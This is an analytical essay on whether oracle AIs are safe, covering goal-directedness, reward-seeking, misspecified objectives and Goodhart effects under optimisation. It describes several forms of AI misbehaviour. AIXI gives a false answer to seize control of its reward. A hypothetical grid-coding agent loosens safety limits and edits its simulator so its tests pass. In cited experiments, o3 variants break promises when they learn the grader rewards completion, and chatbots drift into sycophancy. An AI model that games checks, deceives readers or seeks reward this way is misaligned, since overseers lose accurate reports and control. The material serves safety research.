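If a user asks an oracle for a plan, the danger may not depend on what the oracle wants. *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a paraphrased dialogue with John Wentworth, describes an imaginary list of every possible plan for curing cancer, ranked by how likely each is to work. Wentworth claims that most of the plans near the top involve acquiring resources and power, because these help with almost anything difficult. Most ways of acquiring them are also bad for people, because human values are complicated and relatively few plans respect all of them. This is true before anyone chooses a plan, and an oracle with no goal of its own would still have to pick from the same list, because the question itself sets the criterion for ranking plans.

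This avoids Karnofsky's objection, because an oracle that wants nothing can still give a dangerous answer if most of the answers that fit the question are dangerous. A user could read the plans and reject the bad ones, but according to the dialogue, the user might not recognise them and might have to read a great many before finding a good one.

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, asked in a comment on the dialogue what would happen if the words "cure cancer" were replaced with other tasks. The argument fails for beating a grandmaster at chess, since chess programs do that harmlessly. Ngo guessed that it also fails for proving the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers, but he was willing to concede that it holds for taking over the galaxy. Because the argument is worded the same way for each task, we can't use it to determine where the danger begins or whether curing cancer is past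 that point.

Other readers replied that chess programs are safe because programmers restrict their options to legal moves and can define a win exactly. A general planner that knew about the outside world would have more options. One reader imagined it advising a player to ask the opposing grandmaster how a trip to Madrid went. The grandmaster, who had an affair there, would take the question as a threat and lose on purpose. Ngo accepted that a powerful general agent might do such things, but asked whether the first system able to cure cancer has to be such an agent. He reasoned that humans evolved to be agents, and that machines might outdo them at science without being as good at gaining power.

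A long comment on the same dialogue gives a different reason to expect trouble. A plan for a research programme, if written in advance, would need a branch for every possible sequence of experimental results, which is more than any computer could store. For a large enough task, an oracle can therefore only fail, propose a plan that includes running another reasoning system, or give one step at a time and ask for new observations between steps. The other system's goals matter in the second case, and in the third the oracle is effectively acting in the world. According to the comment, a cure for cancer might still be simple enough to avoid the problem, perhaps through an enormous amount of fast trial and error.

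The plan-space argument is weakest in its claim about "most" plans. The dialogue contains no count of plans, and any count would have to weight each plan by how likely the system is to produce it. Wentworth's description fits a search that treats all workable plans alike, such as the exhaustive program search that returned a fake address reader to the postal service. A system trained on medical journals would probably propose something closer to a clinical trial. The argument is stronger for tasks that can't be accomplished by any plan resembling existing ones, because the system then has to search further from its training examples.

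### Three properties and a test

These arguments concern three different properties of a system, and the word "goal" can refer to any of them.

- *Searching by a criterion.* The system compares options and keeps the one that scores best. Shannon's chess program does this with moves.
- *Having a criterion about the world.* The score depends on a predicted state of affairs, such as when a car will arrive or how many patients will survive.
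- *Choosing answers for their effects.* The system compares possible answers by what will happen once somebody reads them.

Yudkowsky's 2008 argument establishes only that a system that solves new problems must use some criterion to search for solutions. Wentworth's argument also requires the criterion to be about the world, and the user can supply one that is. Karnofsky's tool may meet both conditions. If a doctor asked it for a cancer treatment, it could rank drugs by predicted survival and print the list without considering how the doctor would react. A system has a reason to manipulate its readers only if it chooses answers based on the effects those answers will have.

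One can test for this last property by holding the correct answer fixed, changing what happens when someone reads it, and checking whether the output changes. The idea comes from a causal definition of agents. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) counts a system as an agent if it would adapt its behaviour when its actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to fit a pipe reduces the flow of water perfectly, but it isn't an agent under this definition because it wouldn't change shape if the pipe got wider. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts the same definition because it describes how a system functions without assuming that the system is conscious.

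Their worked example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The floor is icy, so a quarter of the time the mouse slips and goes the wrong way. If it heads right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, compared with 0.30 if it heads left. The odds are then swapped, so that the cheese is usually on the left, and the mouse has time to learn this. If it starts heading left, it was heading right earlier in order to get the cheese.

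The mouse has to learn about the change, and systems differ in when they can learn. Kenton and colleagues point out that a thermostat won't adapt if someone rewires the heater to cool the room, although its designers would have built it differently had they known. Similarly, a neural network usually stops learning once training ends, so the finished network may fail to adapt even though training would have produced a different network in a different world. The test therefore has to be run separately on the finished system and on the system together with whatever made it.

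A calculator given 17 × 24 prints 408, whether the user will then reward it, destroy it or use the number to build a bomb. Its manufacturer might build a different device if customers wanted different answers, but the finished calculator cannot adapt.

AIXI, Hutter's reward maximiser, adapts its answers to how it expects the reader to respond, even when the correct answer stays the same. Suppose 100 cycles remain and honest answers earn an average reward of 0.9, for a total of 90. A particular false answer would earn nothing now but would persuade the reader to give AIXI control of its reward, so that it receives 1 in each of the other 99 cycles, for a total of 99. Once experience has made this prediction likely enough, AIXI gives the false answer. If it expects the reader to ignore the false answer, it gives the correct one, 408.

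A language model trained only to predict the next word of existing text is not trained on how its own readers react. They read its output after the training text was written, so their reactions cannot affect which words were correct in training. A change in how readers would react doesn't change the output unless the model is told about it. The output may change if the prompt describes the consequences of an answer, for instance by stating that the speaker will be fired for answering honestly. People in that position often lie, so a good predictor will predict a lie, and a user who reads the prediction as an answer will receive one. This doesn't show that the model chooses words for their effects, because the new prompt has changed which words are most likely to come next.

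When a chatbot is trained on user approval, the training process clearly adapts to what users approve of. If they start approving of flattery, further training will make the chatbot flatter them, even though the correct answers have not changed. The finished chatbot might only have a habit of flattery, or it might predict the user's reaction and adjust its answer accordingly. We can't tell which by looking at its ordinary answers.

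Training on predicted approval doesn't necessarily avoid the problem. Kenton and colleagues consider a recommendation system that an earlier analysis had judged safe because it maximised the clicks predicted by a model of the user, rather than actual clicks. Developers commonly build such a model from data on how past users behaved. If the recommendations had shifted people's opinions differently, the data would have been different, and so would the model and the recommendations based on it. By the causal test, the whole arrangement still influences people in a goal-directed way.

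### Goals that come from training

Training can give an oracle a goal even if nobody writes one into it. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) calls this implicit agency and suggests two sources. A model that learns to imitate human writing probably also learns to imitate human drives, including self-preservation. Later training then rewards answers for their effect on the people who judge them. The paper's example of the result is sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to tell users what they want to hear.

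Gwern had a similar reaction to GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. The model was trained only to predict text, but it could imitate an agent well enough to make the danger of planning inside a tool seem less theoretical.

Bengio and colleagues distinguish predicting the effects of an answer from choosing the answer because of them. A predictor may correctly forecast that a warning will cause a bank run and still report the true risk. To maintain this separation, they propose consequence-invariant training, in which the effects of deploying the system's answers never influence which system is selected. They reply to arguments like Yudkowsky's that intention has a recognisable statistical sign, which is that a system reliably brings about an outcome that unaimed behaviour would almost never reach. Yudkowsky's narrow target is the tiny fraction of possible answers that an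 accurate predictor must find. To reliably bring about one of a tiny fraction of possible futures, the predictor would need a further signal, which their design withholds.

Training a system with reward doesn't guarantee that it will have a goal either. Alex Turner argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that reward is better understood as something that changes a system than as something the system seeks. Suppose a trainer presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever processing led to the action, which was mostly recognising and picking up rubbish. If the robot later learns what the button does, it has no particular reason to press it, because training strengthened its tendency to collect rubbish rather than to press buttons.

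The usual reply is that training selects for systems that get a lot of reward. Turner answers that it selects just as strongly for everything that accompanies the reward. If the robot is rewarded only for reaching a goal that is also the only red object in the room, training favours robots that seek reward, but also those that seek the goal or red things. Turner, too, cites evolution, which selected humans for replication without making it their main aim. AIXI does maximise reward, but only because Hutter's formula defines it that way, and Turner doubts that any trained system approaches AIXI in the limit.

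This weakens any argument that a system will want reward simply because it was trained with reward. The system may still have other goals that nobody chose, which should also worry someone building an oracle. Turner also limited the essay to certain kinds of reinforcement learning, the method of training by reward, and said he had not analysed what happens when training starts from a language model. That case now matters a great deal. A robot has to discover its reward button, but a language model has already learned about rewards and graders from its training text before reinforcement learning begins, so reinforcement learning can strengthen its existing ability to reason about them.

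*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested this on intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3 model that had received no safety training. The method resembles the test above, with an automated grader in place of the reader. The researchers trained two copies of the same model, each on thousands of invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. They used documents because a model that reads about a grader's preference in its instructions may recognise that it is being tested and respond to that instead of to the preference.

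Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise. In a version from late in training, the copy that had learned that the grader rewards completion broke the promise 87 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for the other copy. In an earlier version, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent. Across 14 coding evaluations, the models also became more likely to follow the grader's supposed preferences in programming style as training went on, while their responses to other authorities changed comparatively little.

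This result is consistent with Turner's claim that reward need not become the goal, but in the case of language models, it seems to weaken the claim that reward usually won't. The late version gave up finishing the task when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty, so it was not simply trying to finish tasks. Højmark and colleagues don't distinguish between a model that seeks approval for its own sake and one that seeks it for some other purpose, and they limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested. The models in this experiment did not try to take over the grader, as AIXI would, but they did change their answers according to what they had learned about who was judging them, which an oracle with no stake in its answers would not do.

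## Objectives that leave out most of what people care about

Premise 3 is that a powerful oracle's objective will omit much of what people care about. Most people would grant this, since nobody has written down everything that matters to them. It is harder to show that the omissions lead to catastrophe rather than just mediocre answers, because plenty of ordinary software has a crude objective and does little harm.

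The mathematical work on this question is mostly about systems that act, but it also applies to an oracle if people carry out whatever plan it ranks highest.

### What happens to the missing variables

In *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), the computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote that a system optimising a function of *n* variables, when its objective depends on only *k* of them, "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, the solution may be highly undesirable.

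Suppose a farming district has a river that carries 100 units of water a day, and an official asks an oracle how to get the largest harvest. Let *x* be the water used for irrigation and *y* = 100 − *x* the water left in the river. The harvest is worth √*x*, and the river is worth √*y* to the people downstream, so each extra unit of water helps less than the one before in either use. The district as a whole cares about √*x* + √*y*, but the official asked only about the harvest.

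The farmers currently use 20 units, for a total value of 4.5 + 8.9 = 13.4. Using 50 units would raise the total to its maximum of 14.1. But the harvest keeps growing beyond 50 units, so the oracle recommends using all 100. That would leave the riverbed dry and reduce the total value to 10, which is less than the current 13.4. An oracle that could only compare plans using up to 50 units would have recommended 50, the best amount.

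The river dries up because it competes with the harvest for water. The objective also omits the colour of the pumping station, but no colour makes the harvest larger, so optimizing for the harvest doesn't push the colour in any direction. Russell's claim allows for such cases, since he says only that optimization will "often" set omitted variables to extreme values.

His observation is most convincing when the objective is to maximise something. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* considers a moderate target. In its example, an AI can make 10 widgets in the conventional way, 15 by working efficiently, 10,000 by dominating the world's widget industry, or 10<sup>60</sup> by taking over the world and optimising the universe for widgets. An AI that maximises widgets would choose the last option, but one with a target of exactly 15 might seem to have no reason to do more than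 work efficiently.

But machines break down and deliveries arrive late, so the number of widgets *v* varies. If the AI's score is −(*v* − 15)<sup>2</sup>, its expected score under a policy π, meaning a rule for how to act, is

$$-\mathrm{Var}(v \mid \pi) - \big(E[v \mid \pi] - 15\big)^2$$

Working efficiently makes the second term zero but doesn't reduce the first, the variance. If output typically varies by 2 widgets, the expected score is −4. An AI that also built spare factories and took control of its suppliers might cut the variation to 0.1 widgets and score −0.01. The search now minimizes uncertainty instead of maximizing output, and controlling more of the world helps with that too.

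A moderate target still helps. Extra control can gain this AI at most 4 points, so even a small penalty for interfering with other people could outweigh that gain. A small penalty would make no difference if the gain were 10<sup>60</sup> widgets. Somebody would have to put the penalty in the objective and make it cover the right kinds of interference.

### A model with shared resources

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved a general result of this kind in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, people value *L* attributes of the world and always prefer more of each. These people give a robot a proxy objective that includes only *J* of the attributes, with *J* < *L*. The attributes share limited resources, so the world can only be in states *s* that satisfy *C*(*s*) ≤ 0, where *C* rises with every attribute. Each attribute also has a minimum value. The robot moves the world through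 feasible states towards the highest possible proxy score.

One example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and utility is the sum of the four. Users have limited attention, so the squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100. The designers include only revenue and engagement in the proxy, because well-being is extremely hard to measure and diversity is costly to measure.

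Suppose the site starts with 3 units each of revenue and engagement and 6.4 each of diversity and well-being, for a utility of 18.8. As the system shifts attention towards revenue and engagement, utility rises to a maximum of 20, when all four attributes are at 5 units. The proxy score is only 10 at that point, and it can reach 14.1 if diversity and well-being fall to zero, which lowers utility to 14.1. Any other pair of attributes in the proxy would have led to the same kind of decline.

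If the robot settles in some final state, every attribute the proxy omits must be at its minimum. Otherwise the robot could lower one of these attributes a little further, use the freed resources to increase one the proxy includes, and get a higher score.

This isn't necessarily a disaster, since the floor might be tolerable. But by the main theorem, however low a level of utility we choose, optimising the proxy will eventually bring utility down to that level or below if the floor of even one omitted attribute is low enough. This holds for every incomplete proxy and every method of optimisation, provided that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than the chosen level. Diminishing returns are the usual reason this condition would hold. The condition is also necessary. If it fails, a robot can optimise some incomplete proxy while still returning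 again and again to acceptable states.

How bad the outcome gets therefore depends on how low the omitted attributes can go. In the farming example, the amount of water in the river can't fall below zero, so the total value never falls below 10. The loss is also limited in the recommendation example, because under the formula a negative amount of diversity would use up attention instead of freeing it. Losses are unlimited only if an attribute can keep getting worse while still freeing resources. But even a limited loss can be catastrophic. If the omitted attribute is the number of people alive, its minimum is zero, which would mean that everyone had died.

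The result depends heavily on the assumption that attributes share resources. Because *C* rises with every attribute, reducing any of them always allows more of the others. But real attributes sometimes support one another. If the river feeds the wells that irrigate the fields, drying it up reduces the harvest, so the oracle has a reason to preserve it. This protects the river only while the harvest depends on it, and a more capable system might find another source of water.

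### How small an error is small enough

Designers can't include everything people care about in an objective, but they might hope that a nearly correct one will lead to nearly ideal results. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives a condition under which this is true. Suppose the objective is a proxy that scores every possible policy within ε of its true value. Then the policy with the highest proxy score is at most 2ε worse than the best policy, because the proxy undervalues the best policy by at most ε and overvalues the chosen one by at most ε.

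On a scale of 0 to 100, choosing a policy by a proxy that is never wrong by more than 1 point can therefore lose at most 2 points, however powerful the search. But this limit holds only if the error is that small on every policy the search could choose, and designers can measure the error only on the policies they test. A powerful search may find a policy unlike any of those, on which the error is much larger.

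An error in the reward can also look small when it is compared with the wrong quantity. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that can reach a goal worth a large reward *M*, but must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state. The proxy gives the correct reward for the goal but also gives *M*/20 for a state that is only a means to it. If *M* is 1,000 and each visit to the goal is followed by 10,000 steps with no reward, pursuing the goal yields an average of about 0.1 per step, while staying at the means yields 50 per step under the proxy. The agent therefore stays there forever, although the true reward is −1 per step. The error is only 5 per cent of the largest reward, but it is hundreds of times the average reward from pursuing the goal, so the 2ε rule gives no protection.

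### A definition of catastrophe

Neither of these results shows how much information a safe objective would need. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) try to calculate this in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They accept that most known examples of reward hacking are harmless and that designers can usually fix them, and ask under what conditions reward hacking would be catastrophic.

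The model has a designer, an agent and an environment. The environment determines how likely each outcome is under each policy. The designer's true preferences are a function, $r^*$, which gives every outcome a value between −1 and 1. These preferences are too complex to write down, so the designer gives the agent a proxy, $\hat r$. The agent then learns exactly how the environment works and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy score. Both functions score only outcomes, so the proxy is a consequentialist objective. An objective that rewarded the agent for imitating human actions would fall outside the model.

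The definition of catastrophe compares two ways of acting in ignorance. An *uninformed policy* is chosen without any information about the environment or what the designer wants. Marklund and colleagues imagine a humanoid robot controlled by a neural network with random settings. It will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. They call the expected value of the best uninformed policy the contemporary value, *V*<sub>0</sub>, and think of it as how well off the designer is before anyone deploys an AI.

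Suppose a superintelligent robot knows exactly how the world works but maximises an arbitrary reward, such as the output of a random neural network that scores camera images. The highest-scoring images may look nothing like the world people know, and the robot would use all its abilities to produce them. The "primordial value", $\bar V$, is the expected true value of maximising the best reward function chosen in ignorance. The authors expect it to be close to zero and far below *V*<sub>0</sub>. This robot is dangerous because it is competent enough to rearrange the world, which the clumsy robot could not have done.

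An outcome counts as catastrophic if the expected value falls below a threshold *V*<sup>†</sup>, which can lie anywhere from slightly above the primordial value to the contemporary value. "Catastrophic" can therefore mean anything from losing nearly everything of value to being somewhat worse off than before. The large gap between the two values is also an assumption. The robot example makes it plausible, but random behaviour is harmless only when the system can't do much damage by accident.

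Marklund and colleagues give the practical example of a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. If it acted at random, the people who run the grid would hardly ever accept its changes. If it maximised a score based on few outages and good results in simulation tests, it could do much more harm. Most outages are protective shutdowns, triggered when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit, so the agent loosens the limits. It then alters the simulator so that the software still passes its tests, and the grid is at risk of a catastrophic blackout. The utility company could fix this fault once someone noticed it, but Marklund and colleagues argue that there are too many possible faults to list and exclude in advance.

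### How much information a safe objective needs

Their first theorem gives a minimum for how much the proxy must reveal about the designer's true preferences. It measures this by mutual information, written $I(r^*;\hat r)$, which is the number of bits that one quantity carries about another. If the designer describes their preferences in a message of fixed length, the message must be at least this long. Theorem 1 states that if the agent's expected performance reaches the threshold, then

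$$I(r^*;\hat r) \;\ge\; \frac{d_{KL}\big(V^\dagger \,\|\, b\big)}{p_{att}}$$

Here *b* is a baseline, equal to the primordial value plus half the standard deviation of the results it averages. The numerator is a KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. In this case it compares a coin that lands heads with probability *V*<sup>†</sup> with a coin that lands heads with probability *b*:

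$$d_{KL}(V^\dagger \| b) = V^\dagger \log_2 \frac{V^\dagger}{b} + (1-V^\dagger)\log_2\frac{1-V^\dagger}{1-b}$$

The denominator, *p<sub>att</sub>*, is the highest attainability of any outcome. An outcome's attainability is the probability that a fully informed agent could bring it about if it tried, averaged over the environments the agent might be in.

A simplified case shows where the formula comes from. Suppose each outcome is either safe, with value 1, or unsafe, with value 0, and one in a hundred is safe. Only one outcome in a million will be attainable, but the designer must rank all the outcomes before learning which. This is like sorting the outcomes at random into a million groups. The agent will be able to reach only one group, and it will choose the top-ranked outcome there.

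To achieve an average value of 0.5, the designer needs a safe outcome at the top of about half the groups. A ranking made in ignorance would manage this in only one group out of a hundred. The improvement costs

$$0.5\log_2\frac{0.5}{0.01} + 0.5\log_2\frac{0.5}{0.99} \approx 2.33 \text{ bits}$$

per group. Making every group safe would cost log<sub>2</sub> 100, or 6.6 bits per group, but here the designer can afford to get half of them wrong. Since each outcome's value is independent of all the others, nothing the designer conveys about one group helps with another. A million groups therefore need about 2.3 million bits.

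That is 0.3 megabytes, about as much plain text as a short novel. Nobody would call this prohibitive. It is only a minimum, however, and a message of that length could still describe the wrong things. Keeping the threshold at 0.5 and changing the other two numbers gives very different results:

| Baseline *b* | KL factor | Minimum if attainability is one in a million | Minimum if attainability is one in a billion |
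|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.33 bits | 0.3 megabytes | 290 megabytes |
| 10<sup>−6</sup> | 9 bits | 1.1 megabytes | 1.1 gigabytes |
| 10<sup>−100</sup> | 165 bits | 21 megabytes | 21 gigabytes |
| 2<sup>−8,000,000,000,000</sup> | 4 trillion bits | 500,000 terabytes | 500 million terabytes |

Marklund and colleagues consider a case like the last row. For their coding agent, an outcome is a complete history of future requests, data and logs, and they estimate that specifying just one might take terabytes. Because any particular history is very unlikely to be attainable, the designer would need a contingency plan listing perhaps millions or billions of safe histories. The plan could therefore take millions or billions of terabytes, more than any designer could supply.

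In the formula, only the KL factor can account for the terabytes. When the baseline *b* is tiny, this factor is roughly *V*<sup>†</sup> log<sub>2</sub>(1/*b*), so it grows only logarithmically as safe outcomes become rarer. A terabyte is 8 trillion bits. To get half a terabyte per entry with a threshold *V*<sup>†</sup> of 0.5, the baseline must be about one in 10<sup>2,400,000,000,000</sup>. Long histories alone don't produce this figure. If one history in a hundred were safe, 6.6 bits would be enough to pick out a safe one, even if writing it down in full took terabytes.

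Safe histories could be this rare if every string of bits counts as a possible history, because nearly all such strings are noise, just as nearly all strings of 500 characters are useless as answers. Safe histories then become exponentially rarer as histories get longer. But a designer could rule out most of the noise with a short instruction, such as requiring the logs to resemble those of a working grid. Whether such instructions are possible depends on how the values of different outcomes are related, and Theorem 1 assumes that these values are unrelated.

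### Testing the assumptions

If the values of outcomes are independent, learning that a blackout at noon is bad reveals nothing about a blackout at one minute past. Human preferences have far more structure than this. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge the limitation, and their Theorem 2 allows for a simple kind of generalisation. They divide the outcomes into cells, where all outcomes in a cell have the same value. The agent knows the division in advance, but the values of different cells are still independent. The formula stays the same except that *p<sub>att</sub>* is now the attainability of the most attainable cell, which is the chance that the agent could reach an outcome in it.

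According to the paper, this need not reduce the bound much, even though one would expect a broad cell to be easier to reach than one exact history. If the environment has no randomness, and all the outcomes in a cell are attainable whenever one of them is, then the cell is exactly as attainable as any single outcome in it, and the bound doesn't change.

The bound would be much lower if each outcome in a cell were attainable independently of the others. Suppose a cell contains a million outcomes, each with a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable. The chance that at least one is attainable is about 63 per cent, and the minimum falls from 2.3 million bits to fewer than 4. Reality presumably lies between these extremes. A grid operator can't produce one exact year of logs, but can quite reliably produce a year without blackouts, a description that fits an enormous number of histories.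 The astronomical figures hold only if there is no broad, safe category of outcomes that a capable agent can reliably reach.

The partition model also favours the designer in one way, since the agent knows which outcomes belong together without being told. If the designer had to explain that a year without blackouts doesn't count when the operators achieved it by cutting off a poor district, the explanation would take extra bits. Both theorems assume that what is attainable reveals nothing about what people value, although a capable agent could learn a good deal about human preferences from the way people have arranged the world.

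Both theorems concern an objective that the designer fixes before the agent learns about the world. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, argues that building AI this way is itself the mistake. He writes that combining a highly competent machine with people who can't state their preferences completely is enough to cause a catastrophe. He concludes that it isn't rational to deploy machines with fixed objectives when those objectives may well differ from ours. Marklund and colleagues agree that an agent should do better if it keeps learning what the designer wants, but they leave open when this would avert catastrophe.

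In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, replacing the proxy at regular intervals doesn't help without further assumptions, because a robot could ruin an omitted attribute for a tiny gain before anyone reacts. The only guaranteed way to avoid a loss is to switch the robot off immediately. Replacing the proxy does help if the robot is efficient, meaning it takes from omitted attributes only as much as it needs to increase the others. People can then base the proxy on whatever they care about most at the moment and revise it as the world changes. In the farming district, the official would ask for a larger harvest until irrigation reached 50 units and then stop.

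This guarantees improvement only if the robot changes the world slowly compared with how fast people react, and doesn't interfere when they revise its objective. If it can also leave the omitted attributes untouched at each step, the process eventually reaches the best possible state. An oracle seems well suited to this approach because people can reconsider what they want between questions, but reconsidering doesn't help if the first plan they carry out does irreversible damage.

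The agent in the model is also a perfect maximiser with complete knowledge of its environment, which amounts to assuming unlimited computing power. Marklund and colleagues prove that a suitably limited agent can do better than the contemporary value even with a poor proxy. They also note that developers often stop training early and then deploy the system without further learning, so it isn't explicitly maximising anything when people use it. They leave to future work the question of whether it might behave as though it were. For an oracle, the theorems apply most directly if it chooses answers for their effects on the world, or if people routinely carry out its highest-scoring plan. They don't apply to Karnofsky's kind of tool, which leaves the decision to its user.

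### Whether language models already know what people value

A further objection is that people no longer need to write human values down for machines. *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* discusses whether GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023, should change researchers' minds about how hard the problem is. The model follows instructions and keeps to moral limits fairly well. Matthew Barnett, who raised the objection, argues that a usable description of human values has turned out to be much easier to obtain than earlier researchers thought, since a model trained largely on ordinary text can already distinguish good outcomes from bad ones about as well as an average person. He doesn't claim that those researchers expected AI systems never to understand human values.

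This matters for the calculation above because the bits can come from a library as well as from a designer's message. Books, court judgments, complaints and advice columns contain a lot of information about what people want. Existing text could plausibly supply the minimum if it is a few megabytes or gigabytes, but not if it is millions of terabytes. Barnett's objection is therefore strong against the upper rows of the table and weak against the last, so how strong someone finds it overall should depend on how much structure they think human values have.

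The usual reply is that knowing what people value is different from pursuing it. A fraudster may understand a victim's wishes very well. Similarly, an AI system's model of the world could describe human preferences accurately while its objective gives them no weight. The minimum in Theorem 1 applies only to the information in the objective, not to whatever else the system knows. Versions of OpenAI's o3 model broke an explicit promise when they had learned that the grader rewarded it, though they probably had the concept of a promise.

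In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett accepts that GPT-4 might understand morality without caring about it, or might even be lying about its motives. He finds this less plausible than the simpler explanation that its good behaviour generalises, as one would expect of a person who had behaved well so far. He regards this as significant evidence, though not proof, that systems smarter than humans will be easy to align, partly because judging an answer is usually easier than producing one.

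Designers could try to close the gap by making the objective the model's prediction of whether people would approve of a plan. Premise 3 would then be much less obviously true, because the objective would include the river, the school and many other things nobody thought to list. But the objective would still be a proxy. Some critics of Barnett's argument say the hard part is working out what people would want after far more reflection than anyone has managed, not answering everyday questions such as whether to call an ambulance. Others doubt that the model's judgements would stay accurate for plans no one has described. By the 2ε rule, those judgements would have to be nearly right about every plan the search could reach, including plans that score well only because the model misjudges them.

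## What happens when a flawed measure is searched harder

According to premise 4, a stronger search exploits more of an objective's errors. Economists call a version of this idea Goodhart's law, which OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* states in its usual wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Taken literally, the law is too strong, because an oracle that compares a million answers by an imperfect score may still return a better one than an oracle that compares a hundred. Whether it does depends on the kind of errors in the score.

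### Measuring the pressure of a search

The simplest way to use more computing power on a question is best-of-n selection. The system draws *n* answers at random from those it would normally give, scores each by the proxy objective and returns the highest-scoring one. This crude method can work well. OpenAI found that choosing the highest-scoring of 64 answers from WebGPT, a model that answered questions by browsing the web, gave better results than a version trained by reinforcement learning.

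The number *n* measures optimisation pressure, but only for this method. Researchers often use the KL divergence between the selected answers and the original ones instead, because they can estimate it for other methods too. For best-of-n it has a simple formula. Rank all possible answers by score, from *u* = 0 for the worst to *u* = 1 for the best. An ordinary answer is equally likely to have any rank, while the winner of *n* draws has rank *u* with density $n u^{n-1}$. The divergence is the average logarithm of that density over the winners:

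$$\int_0^1 n u^{n-1}\,\log\!\big(n u^{n-1}\big)\,du \;=\; \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits. Selecting from 100 answers gives 3.6 nats and selecting from a million gives 12.8, so ten thousand times as much computing produces about three and a half times as much pressure.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is only an upper bound on the divergence. Suppose a system can answer only "heads" or "tails", with equal probability, and "heads" scores higher. A few draws make "heads" almost certain, and further draws change little. The divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula keeps growing with *n*. The formula is nearly exact when the system is unlikely to draw the same answer twice, as with long texts and moderate *n*.

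### When the errors are ordinary noise

Suppose each answer has a true value *V* and a score *U* = *V* + *X*, where *X* is an error. Let *V* and *X* be independent, each with a standard normal distribution, so the average true value is 0.

The best of 100 answers has an average score of about 3.5. Since true value and error vary by the same amount, each accounts for half the winner's score, and the true value is about 1.8. With a million answers the winning score rises to 6.9 and the true value to 3.4. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule for normal distributions centred on zero:

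$$E[V \mid U = u] = u\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(V)}{\mathrm{Var}(V)+\mathrm{Var}(X)}$$

If the error had a standard deviation of 2, only a fifth of the winning score would be true value, but the amount of true value would still grow as the search got stronger.

A user who took the score at face value would overestimate the winning answer's value by 1.8 after a search of 100 answers and by 3.4 after a search of a million. The larger search makes the score a worse guide to the winner's value, as Goodhart's law predicts, but it also finds a better answer.

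### When extreme errors are common

The result changes if the error has a heavy tail, meaning that the probability of a large error falls more slowly than any exponential. In the Cauchy distribution, for example, half of the values lie between −1 and 1, but about one in 19 is above 6 and one in 314 is above 100. A standard normal error exceeds 6 only about once in a billion draws.

The table keeps the same normal distribution of true values and changes only the error:

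| Answers compared | KL divergence by the formula, in nats | Winner's true value, normal error | Winner's true value, Cauchy error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.8 | 0.06 |
| 10,000 | 8.2 | 2.7 | 0.0006 |
| 1,000,000 | 12.8 | 3.4 | 0.000006 |

With Cauchy errors, the gain peaks at about 0.45 when the system compares six answers. As it compares more, the winner is increasingly often an answer with an enormous error, and a mediocre answer is as likely to have such an error as a good one. With a million answers, the search does about as well as picking one at random.

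Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved a general version. Their model picks at random among all answers that score above a threshold and then raises the threshold. As the threshold rises, the expected true value of the chosen answer approaches the average over all answers if error and true value are independent, the error is subexponential, and true value has a finite mean and a sufficiently lighter tail than the error. Being subexponential is slightly stronger than being heavy-tailed, and it means that when the sum of two errors is very large, one of them is nearly always responsible. A companion theorem shows that if the error is independent of true value but has a sufficiently thin tail, and true value has no upper limit, the expected true value instead grows without limit.

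"Catastrophic" is a strong word for the first result, since the user ends up no worse off than with an unselected answer. When errors are independent, searching can't do worse than that on average, because a better answer is always at least as likely to be selected as a worse one. But extra searching can be wasted, and it can lose a gain that a weaker search would have kept.

Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two reward models, neural networks that predict which answers people will prefer. They scored 30,000 strings of random tokens with one model and 16,000 texts from a language model with the other, and both sets of scores looked roughly normally distributed. A targeted search for high-scoring strings found no extreme scores either. But there are more than 10<sup>2000</sup> possible strings of the length they searched, so an unlimited search would go far beyond their tests.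 Some quantities an oracle might be scored on, such as financial returns, are also known to have heavy tails.

### Loopholes that only a strong search reaches

Errors in a score are often related to true value. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the score is exact except for middling answers, those with true values between −1 and 1, where it is noisy. This noise does harm even though it averages zero and has thin tails. If its standard deviation is 2, about one answer in 800 is a middling one that scores above 6, whereas only one in a billion has a true value above 6. However high the threshold is set, nearly all the answers that pass it are middling ones, with true values no higher than 1.

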